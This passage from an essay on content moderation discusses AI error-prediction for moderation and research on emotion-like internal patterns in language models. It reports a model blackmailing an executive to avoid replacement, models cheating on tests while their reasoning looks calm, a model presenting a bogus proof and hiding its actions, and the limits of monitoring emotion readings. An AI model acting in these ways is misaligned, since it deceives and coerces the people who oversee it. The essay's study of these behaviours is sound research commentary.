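The evidence that showing cases to directors would improve policy is indirect. Milgram's participants were less obedient when the victim was closer, which suggests that seeing harm can restrain the people who cause it. But the jurors who saw gruesome photographs gave less weight to the defence, and a director who has just watched one terrible video may write a rule that removes a lot of legitimate news. Choosing the cases at random and showing them alongside figures for how common each problem is should reduce that risk. Staff should also leave out material such as child sexual abuse images, because the law often restricts it and nobody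 needs to see it to know that it is wrong.

For targeting, the equivalent is to show the commanders who set limits on civilian deaths what happened in a sample of strikes under those limits. Some would no doubt get used to what they see, as moderators do.

### Can software know when to ask?

Software might be able to do some of what unease does for a reviewer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts when a language model has made a moderation mistake. The model can answer that a post breaks a rule, that it doesn't, that there isn't enough evidence, or that the rule doesn't settle the matter. A simpler statistical program then estimates how likely the answer is to be right, using the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it chose an inconclusive answer. If the estimate is too low, the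 case goes to a person.

For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the published scores imply that the system sent about 105 of 150 wrong decisions about text (70%) to people, along with about 43 of 750 right ones (6%). That is slightly better than the invented reviewer, who felt uneasy about 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones.

It did worse on short videos. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the scores imply that it caught about three-quarters of the errors in text but only about 8 of 45 in videos. Newer models may well do better. But any score like this is least useful when a model is confidently wrong, and asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making that confidence more reliable.

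When the model answers that the rule doesn't settle a case, that is the closest equivalent here to a moderator's sense that something is wrong with a permitted post. Bachar and colleagues propose sending such cases to the people who update the rules, so the software can help find gaps in a policy. But the model was answering a question about a particular category, such as violence or drugs, so it had no way to report a new kind of cruelty that none of the questions covered.

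How often the software refers decisions to a human also depends on what the company thinks a mistake costs. Bachar and colleagues estimated this from the customers a company would lose through undetected errors, and put the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. At that ratio, even a perfect review pays for itself only if a decision has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, a 1% chance is enough. However accurate the uncertainty score is, a threatened woman who isn't a customer adds little to a calculation based on lost customers, whereas a distressed moderator would at least have noticed her.

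### Refusing and leaving

Software can also refuse a task. Refusal can prevent harm when somebody asks an assistant to cause it, but it is less useful in review work. If a model refuses to look at a violent video, the video goes unjudged, so the model needs to pass the case to somebody else.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ensign and colleagues on models that end a conversation when they appear distressed, and distinguishes this from refusing a request. A company could have a person read the conversations that a model leaves. As with unease, it would first have to compare a sample of these conversations with others, because a model might leave over tedious or confusing messages as well as abusive ones.

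### Emotion-like states inside a model

The models may contain a more direct counterpart to distress. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern, or "emotion vector", that they could look for elsewhere.

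Some of these patterns respond to danger and harm. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose towards a lethal level, with the rest of the message unchanged. According to Anthropic's summary of the research (2026), the "angry" pattern appeared when a user wanted help increasing engagement among young, poorer people who were spending heavily.

The patterns also affect what the model does. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that this rose to 72% when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened "calm". Weakening the "nervous" pattern also made blackmail more common. This result is the nearest parallel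 here to an officer whose dread holds them back.

Anthropic suggests monitoring such patterns for early warning that a model is about to misbehave. This could reveal things that the model's words don't, since strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The method may also work beyond Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar patterns, arranged from pleasant to unpleasant, in two smaller models that anyone can download.

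But a model can behave badly while its distress reading is low. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) examines Anthropic's published findings on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model couldn't prove something, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented the incorrect proof. An alarm set to detect desperation would have stopped just as the model committed to the bad answer. In other tests, strengthening pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening unpleasant ones made such actions rarer.

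Peiris thinks the patterns may really track situations, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional language. The readings would then miss any dangerous situation that has no matching emotion. Anthropic's report describes the model hiding what it had done, but gives no emotion readings for those episodes. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they show no change while other measurements show concealment, emotion readings alone would be a poor safeguard.

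For review work, the readings have the same weakness as a moderator's disgust. The patterns also respond to the emotions of users and characters in stories, so the "afraid" pattern could be as strong for a horror novel as for a real threat. These experiments didn't test whether the readings distinguish a reviewing model's wrong decisions from its right ones.

What a model writes about its feelings may be even less informative. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured expressions of frustration and despair in nine models by giving them tasks, some impossible, and repeatedly rejecting their answers. Such distress is more like a reviewer's fatigue, because it comes from how the conversation is going rather than from anything wrong in the material.

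### A warning without a feeling

An emotion reading could be a useful warning even if the model feels nothing. A company could test its usefulness by comparing error rates when the reading is high and when it is low, as it would with a moderator's unease. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that experiments that change an internal state and observe the effect can show what the state does, but don't establish that it feels like anything. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that their results don't imply any subjective experience.

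Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the states even do what emotions do. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and lasts for a while, but Goldenberg and Gross see no such effects in Claude. They also point out that human emotions don't have one consistent pattern in the brain, so a consistent "fear" pattern in a model looks more like its concept of fear than like fear itself. They may be right, but a warning system could work equally well with the concept or the emotion.

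Whether a machine can take part in moral cost-sharing depends on whether it feels anything. If it gives warnings but feels nothing, it bears none of the burden that Hereth and Evans want those responsible to share. If it does feel something, it might bear some of that burden, but the company would then have protected its moderators by making something else suffer. Danaher says his case for handing tragic choices to machines wouldn't apply to machines that feel.
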